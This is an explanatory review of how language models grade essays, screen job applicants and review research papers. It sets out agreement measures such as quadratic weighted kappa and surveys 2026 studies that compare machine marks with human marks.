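# AI systems that grade and give feedback on people: the evidence from education, hiring and peer review

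## How a language model judges a person's work, and how its judgments are checked

Automated assessment uses software to score, rank or comment on what people write, say or have done in their careers. Much of this software now runs on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Teachers use them to mark essays, employers to screen job applicants, and some scientists to review other scientists' papers. The student, applicant or author may see only the result.

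Marie, a 22-year-old taking an online anthropology course at Southern New Hampshire University, got an A for a three-page essay. In the comments, she found her professor's exchange with ChatGPT, which the professor had posted by accident. According to The Boston Globe's *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it*, the exchange included the grading rubric (the written criteria and score levels) and a request for some "really nice feedback". The grade did Marie no harm, but she stood to lose the teaching, because a request for nice comments settles their tone before anyone has looked at the essay.

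D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman, had spent three tax seasons as a team lead at the software company Intuit when she applied for a promotion in 2024. She recorded a video interview on a platform made by the vendor HireVue. Intuit turned her down, and a later email advised her to "practice active listening". The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) alleges that speech recognition software probably misheard her deaf accent and that a second system scored the faulty transcript. Intuit denies the claims, and HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI assessment.

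Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected AI had written some of the reviews of a paper he had submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. Another author complained of 40 AI-generated questions in a single review, according to Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Authors in this position can have a paper rejected because of a review by someone who may not have read it. ICLR allows reviewers to use a language model if they disclose it and take responsibility for what it writes.

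### From the work to the score

In the basic procedure, the model receives one message containing the question, the mark scheme (rubric), the student's answer and a one-line instruction to mark the answer with that scheme. If the student wrote by hand, the message also includes an image of the handwriting. The model returns a single whole number. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, June 2026) reports tests of this procedure with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and other models on 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Fox, Samra and Jung work for Medly AI, which sells exam preparation.

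One maths question used by Fox and colleagues asks for the highest common factor of 84 and 126. The mark scheme gives one mark for a correct method and one for the answer, 42, so the model only has to check the student's working for those two things. The criteria for an English question are less definite. For a story about an unexpected visitor, the scheme offers up to 24 marks for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy, and for each the marker picks the best fit from a ranked set of descriptions. Both examiners gave one student's story 19 out of 40. The models had to turn the same descriptions into a mark with little or no intermediate reasoning, because the researchers ran each at its lowest reasoning setting to see how cheap marking could be.

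A teacher can ask a language model for comments as well as a score, and some tools also give reasons, though these may not explain the score. An employer may want applicants ranked. In *Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a lawsuit of January 2026, two job applicants allege that the recruitment company Eightfold runs data about candidates through its own language model and ranks them from 0 to 5 by "likelihood of success", and that employers often discard the low-ranked ones before anyone looks at their applications. When the work is spoken, software must first turn the recording into text, and any errors in the transcript carry over into the score. The ACLU cites a study in which speech recognisers got an average of half the words spoken by deaf and hard-of-hearing people wrong.

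Medly's set-up is an example of zero-shot scoring, in which a general model works from instructions alone, with no marked examples or extra training. The wording of those instructions matters, and more detail does not always help. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) gave five open-weight models either the full rubric or only the scale and the names of the traits to score. For the strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B (a 2024 model, well behind current ones), the full rubric brought scores closer to human ones when it gave a single overall mark, but moved them further away when it scored six traits of an essay. The researchers suspect that long descriptions of many traits interfere with each other, but they did not test this.

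A developer can instead put marked examples into the prompt. CoGrader, a company whose tool marks practice essays for Texas teachers, gives the model the state's published scoring guides as calibration, according to the press release in EdTech Chronicle, *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026). This takes little work, but it can make test results misleading if the test reuses the same examples. CoGrader took its test answers from the state's scoring guides and rater-training materials, so unless it kept test and calibration material separate, the prompt may have included the official scores for some of the test answers.

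Training a model on local marks takes more work. The developer collects essays that people have already scored with the local rubric and adjusts the model until its scores come close to theirs. For decades, developers built essay scorers by measuring surface features such as length, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary, then fitting a statistical formula that used these features to predict human scores. A public contest in 2012, the Automated Student Assessment Prize, made such systems widely known. Neural networks later learned their own features from the text, and general language models then removed the need to collect marked essays.

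In pairwise comparison, the language model picks the better of two pieces of work instead of scoring each on a scale. After many such choices, a statistical model places every piece on a common line. In the usual version, each piece $i$ has a quality value $\theta_i$, and the chance that it beats piece $j$ is $1/(1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)})$. Daisy Christodoulou and Chris Wheadon, whose company No More Marking sells this kind of assessment to schools, report in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026) that their AI judges pick the same piece of creative writing as a human judge 82 to 83% of the time. Two human judges agree about 85% of the time.

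### Measuring agreement

Nearly every test of these systems starts by measuring agreement, which is how closely two markers' scores for the same work match. Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and the same system can look excellent on one measure and useless on another.

Exact agreement is the share of works to which two markers give the same score. Agreement within one point also counts scores that differ by one. CoGrader's headline figure uses the looser measure: its grader came within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers. Exact agreement was 80.4%. This figure is more informative because a short scale leaves little room to miss by more than one point, and particularly because the company also found that two trained state raters matched exactly only 63 to 75% of the time.

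Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A constant gap between the scores does not affect it, so a machine that marks everyone two points lower than a human marker does can still correlate perfectly with that marker. Signed error measures this gap by averaging the machine score minus the human score over all the works. The average is positive if the machine is more lenient than the human overall and negative if it is harsher.

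Most research on essay scoring reports quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1968. It corrects for chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of works that the human scored $i$ and the machine scored $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two markers' scores were unrelated, which is the proportion of human scores equal to $i$ times the proportion of machine scores equal to $j$. The top of the fraction is thus the actual average squared gap between the two markers' scores, and the bottom is the average squared gap that unrelated scores would produce. Identical scoring gives 1 and chance-level scoring gives 0.

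Suppose a human marker's scores on a five-point scale are split evenly between 2, 3 and 4, and a machine gives everything a 3. The squared gaps between their scores are 1, 0 and 1, which average 2/3. The chance level is the average squared gap when the machine's scores are paired with the human's at random. It is also 2/3, because the machine always gives a 3. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 minus the ratio of the actual average to the chance level, so here it is 1 − 1 = 0, even though every machine score is within one point of the human's. A second machine that always gives one point more than the human has an average squared gap of 1 and a chance level of 7/3, so its QWK is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.

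| | Machine that always gives 3 | Machine that always adds one point |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 33% | 0% |
| Within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation | undefined (its scores never vary) | 1 |
| Signed error | 0 | +1 |
| QWK | 0 | 0.57 |

The machine that adds a point has put every student in the right order, and subtracting one would make it perfect. Nothing can rescue the other machine, which has learned nothing about the students, yet it wins on exact agreement and on signed error. Some algebra shows why QWK separates them. The formula is equivalent to

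$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(H,M)}{\text{Var}(H)+\text{Var}(M)+(\bar M-\bar H)^2}$$

where $H$ and $M$ are the human and machine scores and $\bar H$ and $\bar M$ their averages. A machine whose scores do not move with the human's has zero covariance, and so zero QWK, however safe its guesses.

Some real graders behave like milder versions of the always-3 machine. Kucia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B score the content of essays by learners of English on a five-point scale. With the full rubric, its signed error was only 0.02, but exact agreement was 12% and QWK was 0.41. The model's scores also varied less than the human scores (a standard deviation of 0.71 against 0.99). This is a sign of score compression, in which a marker gives too many middling scores and so rates weak work too high and strong work too low.

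QWK also depends on who is in the sample. Errors of the same size produce a lower figure in a class of similar students than in a wide mix, because the variances in the denominator are smaller. Medly's sample deliberately covers the full range of attainment, so a teacher with one narrow ability group should expect a lower figure. A fixed standard for a "good" QWK is of limited use for this reason, and because people agree more on some tasks than on others. Medly's two examiners reached a QWK of 0.84 with each other in maths but only 0.65 in English. Fox and colleagues therefore average the model's QWK with each examiner and compare that average with the examiners' QWK with each other. A model can score higher in this comparison without any special insight, because the quirks of both examiners lower their agreement with each other, while each comparison with the model involves the quirks of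 only one.

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of bias

Marking is reliable if repeated or independent marking gives the same result, and valid if the score measures what it is meant to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon give the example of a ten-word spelling test, which any two markers will score the same but which reveals little about how well a child writes. They find that their AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do, but they make clear that this establishes only reliability. A machine that measured only essay length would be perfectly consistent, but it would do damage over time because teachers would learn to teach long-winded writing.

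Agreement with human scores is evidence of validity, but that evidence is only as good as the human scores. In one large set of American school essays that Kucia and colleagues used, human scores correlated with word count at 0.71, and Llama 3.1 70B's scores at 0.47. They conclude that the human markers confused length with quality and that the model kept closer to the rubric. That may be right, but better writers also tend to have more to say, and the correlations are consistent with both explanations. Christodoulou and Wheadon add some evidence that doesn't depend on matching individual human scores. Their AI judges' results rise with children's age as earlier research on children's writing would predict, quickly at first and then more slowly. This is a good kind of check, although the findings are a vendor's about its own product.

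Many papers on marking use "bias" to mean signed error, which is easily confused with group bias. Group bias is a difference in treatment linked to race, gender, language, disability, age or a similar trait rather than to the quality of the work. A machine that takes one point off everybody has a signed error of −1 but no group bias. Signed error can also be zero when group bias is severe, as when a machine adds a point for one group and takes a point off another of the same size for equally good work.

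Language models grade more leniently than humans in some studies and more harshly in others. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports leniency, while Kucia and colleagues mostly found harshness. In their study, Llama 3.1 70B scored the grammar of English learners' essays about one point too low out of five. The model may discriminate against learners, but every writer in that set was a learner, so the result cannot show whether a native speaker with the same mistakes would have scored higher.

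### What different studies can show

A comparison with human marks, like Medly's, shows how often a machine and a person agree, but not which was right when they differ. Christodoulou, who reviews the big human–AI disagreements after every assessment, writes that most of them come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

To find out what causes a score, researchers need a controlled experiment, in which they change one thing and keep everything else the same. In an identity-swap test, for instance, they change only the cues about who the person is, such as a name, so any change in the score is caused by those cues. It is harder to infer how often such cues alter real decisions, since an employer may use a different model or overrule the model's score.

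A field trial randomly assigns real students or applicants to machine or human judgment and follows what happens to them. It provides the best evidence on consequences such as learning or getting hired, but it is slow, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results appear.

Records from schools and conferences that already use these systems reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Government Technology reports that people blamed AI grading errors for 1,400 incorrect scores on Massachusetts's state tests in one year. This count includes only the errors that somebody noticed, and without a matching count for human markers it cannot show that machines do worse.

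Lawsuits can force a company to disclose how its system works, which no outside researcher can do, but early rulings mostly concern what the plaintiffs are allowed to argue. In June 2026 a federal judge let California discrimination claims go forward against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that the judge held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a link to California. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates. Eightfold has told a court that the applicants suing it present "a distorted account" of its platform, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026).

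## Machine marks compared with teachers' and examiners' marks

Many studies have compared language models' marks with human marks, and their results range from chance-level agreement to near-identical scoring. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. In its first version, agreement was mostly between 0.30 and 0.80, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) or correlation. This range excludes extreme QWK values, which went as low as −0.10 and as high as 0.97. A 2026 revision drops the typical range and compares the results with 0.70, a customary minimum for automated scoring, which many of them don't reach.

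Li and colleagues had good reason not to calculate an average. Some studies reported only their best result, while others reported dozens of results. Small changes in method also changed the figures a lot. When Masikisiki and colleagues (2023) added example essays to their prompt, ChatGPT's agreement with human markers rose from 0.14 to 0.53. Of the 65 studies, 55 concerned language learning. Nearly half used GPT-4 and a third used GPT-3.5, both long since replaced. The synthesis is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would mark an essay in another subject, such as psychology.

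### Three studies from 2026

The best results come from a study by Fox and colleagues at Medly AI, in which two examiners independently marked each mock GCSE answer. In English, GPT-5.5's agreement with the examiners was 0.75, compared with 0.65 between the examiners themselves. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14), but the English test had only 899 answers to eight questions.

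This comparison favours the model, because the errors of both examiners lower the examiners' figure. A fairer benchmark is a marker who makes no errors, who would agree with each examiner at about 0.8 if the examiners' own errors are independent. GPT-5.5's 0.75 suggests that its marks are less erratic than a single examiner's but still contain some error.

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) reports much weaker results on 1,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10 (roughly ages 11 to 16), which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. Rangel and Davalos gave the official rubric to 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best model, GLM-5.2, agreed with the human scores at 0.604, and the median model at 0.481. Human raters agree with each other at 0.745 on the full dataset.

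They also tested four of Anthropic's closed models, but only on the first 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734. With so few essays, the 95% interval for Fable 5.1 is wide, from 0.59 to 0.85, and overlaps those of the best open-weight models. The strongest closed models may well have caught up with human raters on this task, but checking that would require running them on the other 950 essays.

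In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) compared AI marks with human marks on 761 psychology assignments, which staff at three British universities had marked out of 100 for students' degrees. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same work without giving them any marked examples. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose prompts and tested on the rest. Agreement was passable at Cambridge and poor at Manchester Metropolitan, where the average of the models' marks fell in the same degree class as the human mark only 35% of the time.

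| Work marked | Best machine–human QWK | Human–human QWK |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE English (Fox and colleagues) | 0.75 (GPT-5.5) | 0.65 |
| GCSE maths | 0.86 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.84 |
| GCSE sciences | 0.74 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.69 |
| 1,000 US school essays (Rangel and Davalos) | 0.604 (GLM-5.2) | 0.745 |
| First 50 of those essays | 0.748 (Claude Fable 5.1) | not reported |
| Psychology, Cambridge (Corsi and colleagues) | 0.616 (three models averaged) | not measured |
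| Psychology, Nottingham | 0.420 (three models averaged) | not measured |
| Psychology, Manchester Metropolitan | 0.345 (three models averaged) | not measured |

### How much human markers disagree

Each psychology assignment had only one human mark, so Corsi and colleagues took their benchmark for agreement between human markers from older research. Dracup (1997) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers across the compulsory units of a British psychology degree, and lower correlations for optional units. Laming (1990) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 for university exam answers. GPT-5.4's rank correlation with the human marks at Cambridge was 0.67, which is within both ranges. At the other two universities, the best single model's correlations were 0.46 and 0.43, just below both ranges.

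These ranges are so wide that it is only mildly reassuring when a machine falls within them. If two markers correlate at 0.47 and their errors are independent, more than half the variation in marks comes from the markers rather than the work. Students' marks on such a course already depend heavily on luck, and a machine could match a second marker there while still marking poorly.

Unreliable human marks also make machines look worse than they are. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.47, even a flawless machine's scores would correlate with one marker's at only about 0.69. Some of the shortfall at Manchester Metropolitan could therefore be noise in the human marks, but nobody can work out how much without second marks.

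### Middling marks for strong and weak work

In the psychology study, the models' marks covered a narrower range than the human marks. The models marked work that humans had put below 50 an average of 11.6 points too high, and First-class work (70 or above) an average of 11.9 points too low. A student with a First from the human markers would usually have dropped a class. For work with human marks of 60 to 64, the models' marks were an average of 1.7 points too low. When two assignments' human marks differed by ten points, the marks the models typically gave them differed by 2.5 to 3 points.

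Some of this compression would happen even with a perfect marker. The assignments with the highest human marks include some that went to a generous marker, and the lowest include some that went to a harsh one, so accurate marks for both groups would be closer to the middle. If Dracup's correlations apply, a perfect marker would shrink a ten-point gap in human marks to between 4.7 and 9.3 points. The models' gap of 2.5 to 3 points is well below that range, so they do compress the marks.

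Rangel and Davalos also found that models compress scores toward the middle of the scale, using a simpler count. Of the scores their open-weight models gave, 97% were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. Essays that human raters had given a 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and those given a 1 got 2.15. Kimi-K2.6 compressed scores like the rest, even though its signed error was only −0.01.

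Nobody has established the cause of this compression. It appears in models from many developers, so one company's training is unlikely to explain it. Rangel and Davalos point out that very good and very bad essays are rare, and suspect that the rubric gives a model the least guidance on them. A model may also default to a typical mark when its estimate of an essay's quality is uncertain, though neither study tests this.

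### Why averaging several models did not help

Universities often use a second marker to even out the first one's mistakes, and averaging the marks of several language models applies the same idea. Corsi and colleagues found that averaging gave no reliable gain over the best single model at any of the three universities. At Cambridge, the plain average of the three models had a QWK of 0.616, compared with 0.609 for GPT-5.4 alone. Averaging did mean that a university didn't have to guess which model would suit it, since GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two.

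Averaging works only if markers make different mistakes. When three markers' errors have the same variance and each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the average of their marks keeps this share of the error variance:

$$\frac{1+2\rho}{3}$$

If the three models' errors were independent, $\rho$ would be 0 and averaging their marks would leave a third of the variance. After allowing for the human mark, the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.78. At 0.76, by the formula, 84% of the variance remains, so averaging removes very little. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected from independent errors.

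Running one model repeatedly does not help either, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. When each model marked 165 assignments five times, the degree class stayed the same for 87 to 99% of them, depending on the model. Combining models did not help Rangel and Davalos with essays. Taking the median score of their three best models gave 0.594, slightly below GLM-5.2 on its own.

Some of what is counted here as model error may be error in the human marks. If a human marker misjudged an assignment and three models judged it correctly, all three models would be counted as wrong in the same direction. Corsi and colleagues note that the models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the human marks least, and conclude that agreement among models is not evidence that they are correct. Noisier human marks at that university could produce the same result.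 The paper's practical warning that a university that checks one model's marks with another will mostly get the same judgement again holds up better.

### Rubrics and other instructions

A better prompt might fix compression. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each model, covering every combination of three choices with three options each. The prompt included no rubric, a short list of grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric. It included no information about the usual spread of grades, that information alone, or that information with a warning that language models bunch their marks. They told the model to choose a mark directly, score each criterion, or pick a degree class first.

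The full rubric raised Gemini 3 Flash's average error by 1.26 points and made almost no difference to the other two models. The best prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini contained no rubric. Information about the usual spread of grades cut the average error by about half a point for both models, but the warning about bunching did not improve any model's marks and made Claude's slightly worse.

This result is odd because a rubric is supposed to set out what counts. Kucia and colleagues found that a full rubric helped Llama 3.1 70B give a single overall mark, and Li and colleagues reported higher agreement in studies that supplied detailed rubrics and examples. Most likely, the rubrics were of different kinds. A GCSE maths scheme gives the answer to one question, whereas the universities' rubrics had to cover 87 different assignments between them, so they could only describe good work in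 general terms. A model has probably already learned roughly what those general standards are.

### What the models reward

In the psychology study, the models' marks were more closely related to surface features of the writing than human marks were. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 such features in each assignment, including length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and errors. Human marks correlated reliably with five of them, and the averaged machine marks with 20. Together with the university, the features explained 32 to 37% of the variation in each model's marks, compared with 11% for human marks. Sentence complexity helped predict the machine marks but had no detectable relation to the human ones.

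Noise in the human marks accounts for part of this difference, because no feature of the writing can predict a marker's mood. Correcting for this noise with the lowest of Dracup's correlations would raise the 11% to about 24%, still below the figure for any of the models. The correlations between writing features and marks don't show that complicated sentences caused higher marks, since students who write them may also argue better in ways that the models detected. But language background and schooling also affect these features, so whether the features themselves raise marks matters for fairness.

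Models also penalise small mistakes more than people do. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and from Llama 2 to Llama 4. On two sets of American school essays, agreement between pairs of human raters was 0.72, while no model's agreement with the raters exceeded about 0.30. The models tended to give higher marks than the raters did to short, thin essays that addressed the question, and lower marks to long, well-developed ones with minor errors. Every essay with the top human score contained at least one error that a grammar checker could find, usually a spelling mistake, so the raters evidently did not penalise these errors.

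*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* reports a similar contrast in 505 English essays by Chinese high school students. The model, Qwen, put more weight on accurate grammar and sophisticated vocabulary, while the human raters put more on content and visual presentation. A student can't easily spot this difference from the comments. Mathew and colleagues found that models' praise and criticism generally matched the scores they gave, so a wrong score is likely to come with comments that support it.

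School essay raters seem to prefer longer essays. Rangel and Davalos found the same contrast as Kucia and colleagues. Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with word count, compared with 0.42 for the median model's scores. That model scored the shortest fifth of essays about half a point higher than the human raters did, and the longest fifth nearly 0.8 points lower. If the raters were rewarding length itself and not better-developed arguments, some of the models' differences from human scores are improvements.

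### Calibration, and a 610-word essay

A school can correct some of these errors by calibration, in which teachers mark a small sample and the school uses their marks to convert the machine's scores to the local scale. The simplest method adds a constant to every score. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude Opus 4.6's marks raised its QWK across the three universities from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7.

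Compression is harder to correct. Corsi and colleagues also stretched the marks to match the spread of human marks, which raised Claude's QWK further, to 0.49. But the average error rose to 7.6, slightly worse than with no correction, because stretching the marks also enlarged the errors in them. A university that judged the system by QWK alone would have chosen the version with the larger errors.

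Rangel and Davalos went further and put essay length into the correction. In one trial they used 100 human-scored essays to fit the formula

$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,\bar m + 1.39 \ln L$$

where $\bar m$ is the average score from the three best open-weight models and $L$ is the number of words. To turn $s$ into a score from 1 to 6, they start at 1 and add a point for each of five cut-points that $s$ passes: 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03.

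Take a 610-word essay to which all three models gave a 3. The natural logarithm of 610 is about 6.41, so

$$s \approx -6.91 + 0.57 \times 3 + 1.39 \times 6.41 \approx 3.71$$

(Rangel and Davalos give 3.68, presumably because they rounded the printed coefficients.) The calculated value is above the first three cut-points but not the fourth, so the essay gets a 4. Calibration moved the essay's score toward the human score of 5, but only because of the essay's length.

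The formula gives length a surprising amount of weight. If the models still gave 3s, the same student would get a 3 for a 400-word essay and a 5 for an 800-word one. Doubling the length adds 0.96 to $s$, while an extra point from all three models adds only 0.57.

Combining model scores with essay length matched human scores about as closely as two human raters match each other. Across repeated trials with 100 human-scored essays, the method reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual measure of agreement, of 0.758 on the remaining essays. With only 25 scored essays it reached 0.716. Length alone reached 0.688, above every uncalibrated open-weight model on the full sample. The method mostly carried over to essay questions not used in the fitting, averaging 0.74, but on one question, about car-free cities, it did worse than the best uncorrected model.

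Counting words almost meets the 0.70 standard, which is a good reason to distrust the standard. Rangel and Davalos themselves warn that scoring by length can reward verbosity, and advise against it for decisions that matter. They recommend that researchers publish a length-only result as a baseline, so that readers can see how much a language model adds. This baseline would make most studies of essay scoring easier to interpret.

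### Short answers

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from earlier studies, all on the same ten short-answer questions for American schoolchildren. Hardy found no sign that tasks that are easy for human markers are easy for language models, and some questions on which human markers agreed most were among the hardest for the models. Models did worse on reading questions, where the marker must work out what a child meant, than on science questions.

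GPT-style models, which produce text one piece at a time, also did worse on average than encoders, an older type of model that takes in the words on both sides of each word at once. Hardy warns that the direction of these effects can be trusted but their size can't. The finding about difficulty is even less certain, because it comes from only ten questions and the estimate is compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

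Hardy also noticed that nearly all the other papers using these questions left some of them out or did not report QWK, and accuses researchers of hiding bad results. That is a guess about motives, though selective reporting would make the published record too rosy. (Hardy's paper also contains a small demonstration in which a student's stated race changed ChatGPT's score.)

Fox and colleagues' maths and science results look much better than this. Their students were older, their models were newer, and their mark schemes often gave the exact step or answer that earned each mark, which isn't possible for a question like "explain what the author means".

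### Why the 2026 studies disagree

The type of mark scheme probably explains much of the gap between the GCSE and psychology results too, but not all of it. GPT-5.5 still reached 0.75 in GCSE English, which involves open-ended writing and best-fit descriptions. The samples also differ. Fox and colleagues deliberately covered the full range of attainment, which tends to raise QWK, while most psychology marks were in the 50s, 60s and low 70s.

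Manchester Metropolitan had the widest spread of marks of the three universities but the lowest agreement, so a narrow range of marks is not the main problem there. Corsi and colleagues calculated that the mix of grades accounted for only 12% of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The rest came from larger errors on work of the same grade. The assignments, the students' writing or local marking habits could explain these larger errors, but the study could not separate their effects.

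Differences between model versions are a less convincing explanation for the gap between these two studies. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are closely related, so it would be surprising if one update raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.75. Newer or more expensive models were not reliably better on the American essays. GLM-5.3 scored 0.50, while GLM-5.2 scored 0.60, and Kimi-K2.6 cost 25 times as much to run as Gemma-4-31B but agreed less with the human raters.

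Over longer periods, model versions matter more. Mathew and colleagues' poor results partly reflect models that few schools would now choose. Journal publication adds to the delay. *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, published in June 2026, covers ten models, including ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fable 5.1's result on 50 essays is a hint that the gap on school essays may be closing.

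The human benchmark may matter more than any of this. Medly had two qualified examiners mark every answer with the same detailed scheme, which gave the models a fairly consistent target and the researchers a direct measure of human disagreement. The psychology marks came from many staff on 50 modules. Corsi and colleagues could not get second marks, so they could not tell whether GPT-5.4 did as well as a second marker at Cambridge would have, or fell far short.

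Medly sells exam preparation, wrote the mock exams itself and has a commercial interest in showing that machines can mark them. Corsi and colleagues declare no competing interests. Medly's interest is no reason to dismiss its figures, particularly as the company has published part of its data for others to check, but an exam board's test on real GCSE scripts would be stronger evidence.

The studies conflict less than their headlines do. It is plausible that current models can act as a second marker for GCSE-style questions with detailed mark schemes but mark undergraduate coursework badly. A university cannot rely on Medly's result, or even Cambridge's, for its own marking. It would need to test the exact model and prompt on its own students' work, preferably with two independent human marks for each piece, and repeat the test when the model changes.

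### Lenient or harsh?

In August 2026, Times Higher Education reported on a paper claiming that AI tools typically give higher marks than humans. Judging by its subject and timing, the paper is probably a study by Cardiff University and the University of Melbourne. Two days earlier, IT之家 had reported in a Chinese news item, *卡迪夫大学新研究* (2026), that the researchers in that study used two versions of ChatGPT on 50 pieces of bioscience work and concluded that generative AI could not yet judge students' writing as reliably as human teachers.

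By contrast, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) reported in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* that ChatGPT and Llama generally scored school essays lower than human raters did. All three models in the psychology study also marked lower on average, by between 0.8 and 4.2 points depending on the model and university.

Compression can produce findings of both leniency and harshness. The psychology models were about right for work worth 60, too generous below that and too harsh above it. A study using mostly weak assignments would therefore find them lenient, while one using mostly strong assignments would find them harsh. This means a high average alone is not evidence that a model is flattering students.

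Models also differ in how harshly they mark overall. Among Rangel and Davalos's 18 open-weight models, signed error ranged from −0.49 to +0.28 on the six-point scale, and 12 were harsh. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4 differed by about a third of a point. In GCSE English, Fox and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were close to neutral, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the harshest.

The same model's marks can change with its instructions. On essays from the same American collection, Kucia and colleagues measured a signed error of −1.47 for gpt-oss-120b when they gave it only the scale, and −0.68 when they added the full rubric. Rangel and Davalos, with a different prompt and a smaller sample, got −0.38. To find out whether a tool is lenient, a teacher has to test it with the prompt the school will use, and look at weak and strong work separately.

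## Machine judgments of research papers and job applications compared with experts' judgments

Examiners marking GCSE maths have a scheme that lists what earns each mark. Reviewers of research papers judge vaguer things, such as whether a finding is new and important, and recruiters judge how well someone would do a job they haven't started. Competent people often disagree about both, so researchers testing a machine have no agreed answer to compare its judgments with.

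In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, tested how consistently experts judge papers by having two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Individual reviews are even less consistent. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) calculated that a single reviewer's score at ICLR 2025 had a reliability of 0.33, where 1 would mean that reviewers always agreed. Averaging the scores of the usual four reviewers raises this to 0.66, so even a perfect judge of what those reviewers were trying to measure would correlate with their average at only about 0.81.

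This noise makes agreement with past decisions a poor test of whether a machine makes good ones. If a model matched one NeurIPS committee's decisions far better than the other committee did, it would have to be picking up the first committee's tastes as well as the quality of the papers. Past decisions can also contain consistent errors. If a firm's recruiters undervalue people without a degree, a model that copies them will do the same, and this will raise its score on a test of agreement.

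Hiring has the further problem of missing outcomes. Suppose an employer hires 20 of 100 applicants, and a model would have chosen 12 of the same people and 8 others. The employer can see how the 12 did in the job, but not how the 8 would have done. Even among the people hired, scores look less useful than they are. If scores correlate at $r$ with job performance across all applicants, and the employer hires on those scores, the standard formula for the correlation among the people hired is

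$$r_{\text{hired}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the spread of scores among those hired divided by the spread among all applicants. With $r = 0.5$ and $u = 0.5$, the correlation falls to 0.28. Papers are easier to follow up, because authors often publish a rejected paper elsewhere.

### Three models on 300 conference papers

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, August 2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The sample had 100 oral papers (accepted and selected for a talk), 100 posters (the ordinary form of acceptance) and 100 rejected papers, with similar topics in each group. After the researchers had removed any sign of the decision, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, with the same instructions and no web access.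 The models rated papers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 6 means just good enough to accept.

| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average for each paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none reliably separated papers chosen for oral presentation from those chosen for posters. They also used a narrow range of scores, never giving a 0 or a 10. Gemini was the most lenient, and a conference that followed its ratings would have accepted at least half of the papers that ICLR rejected.

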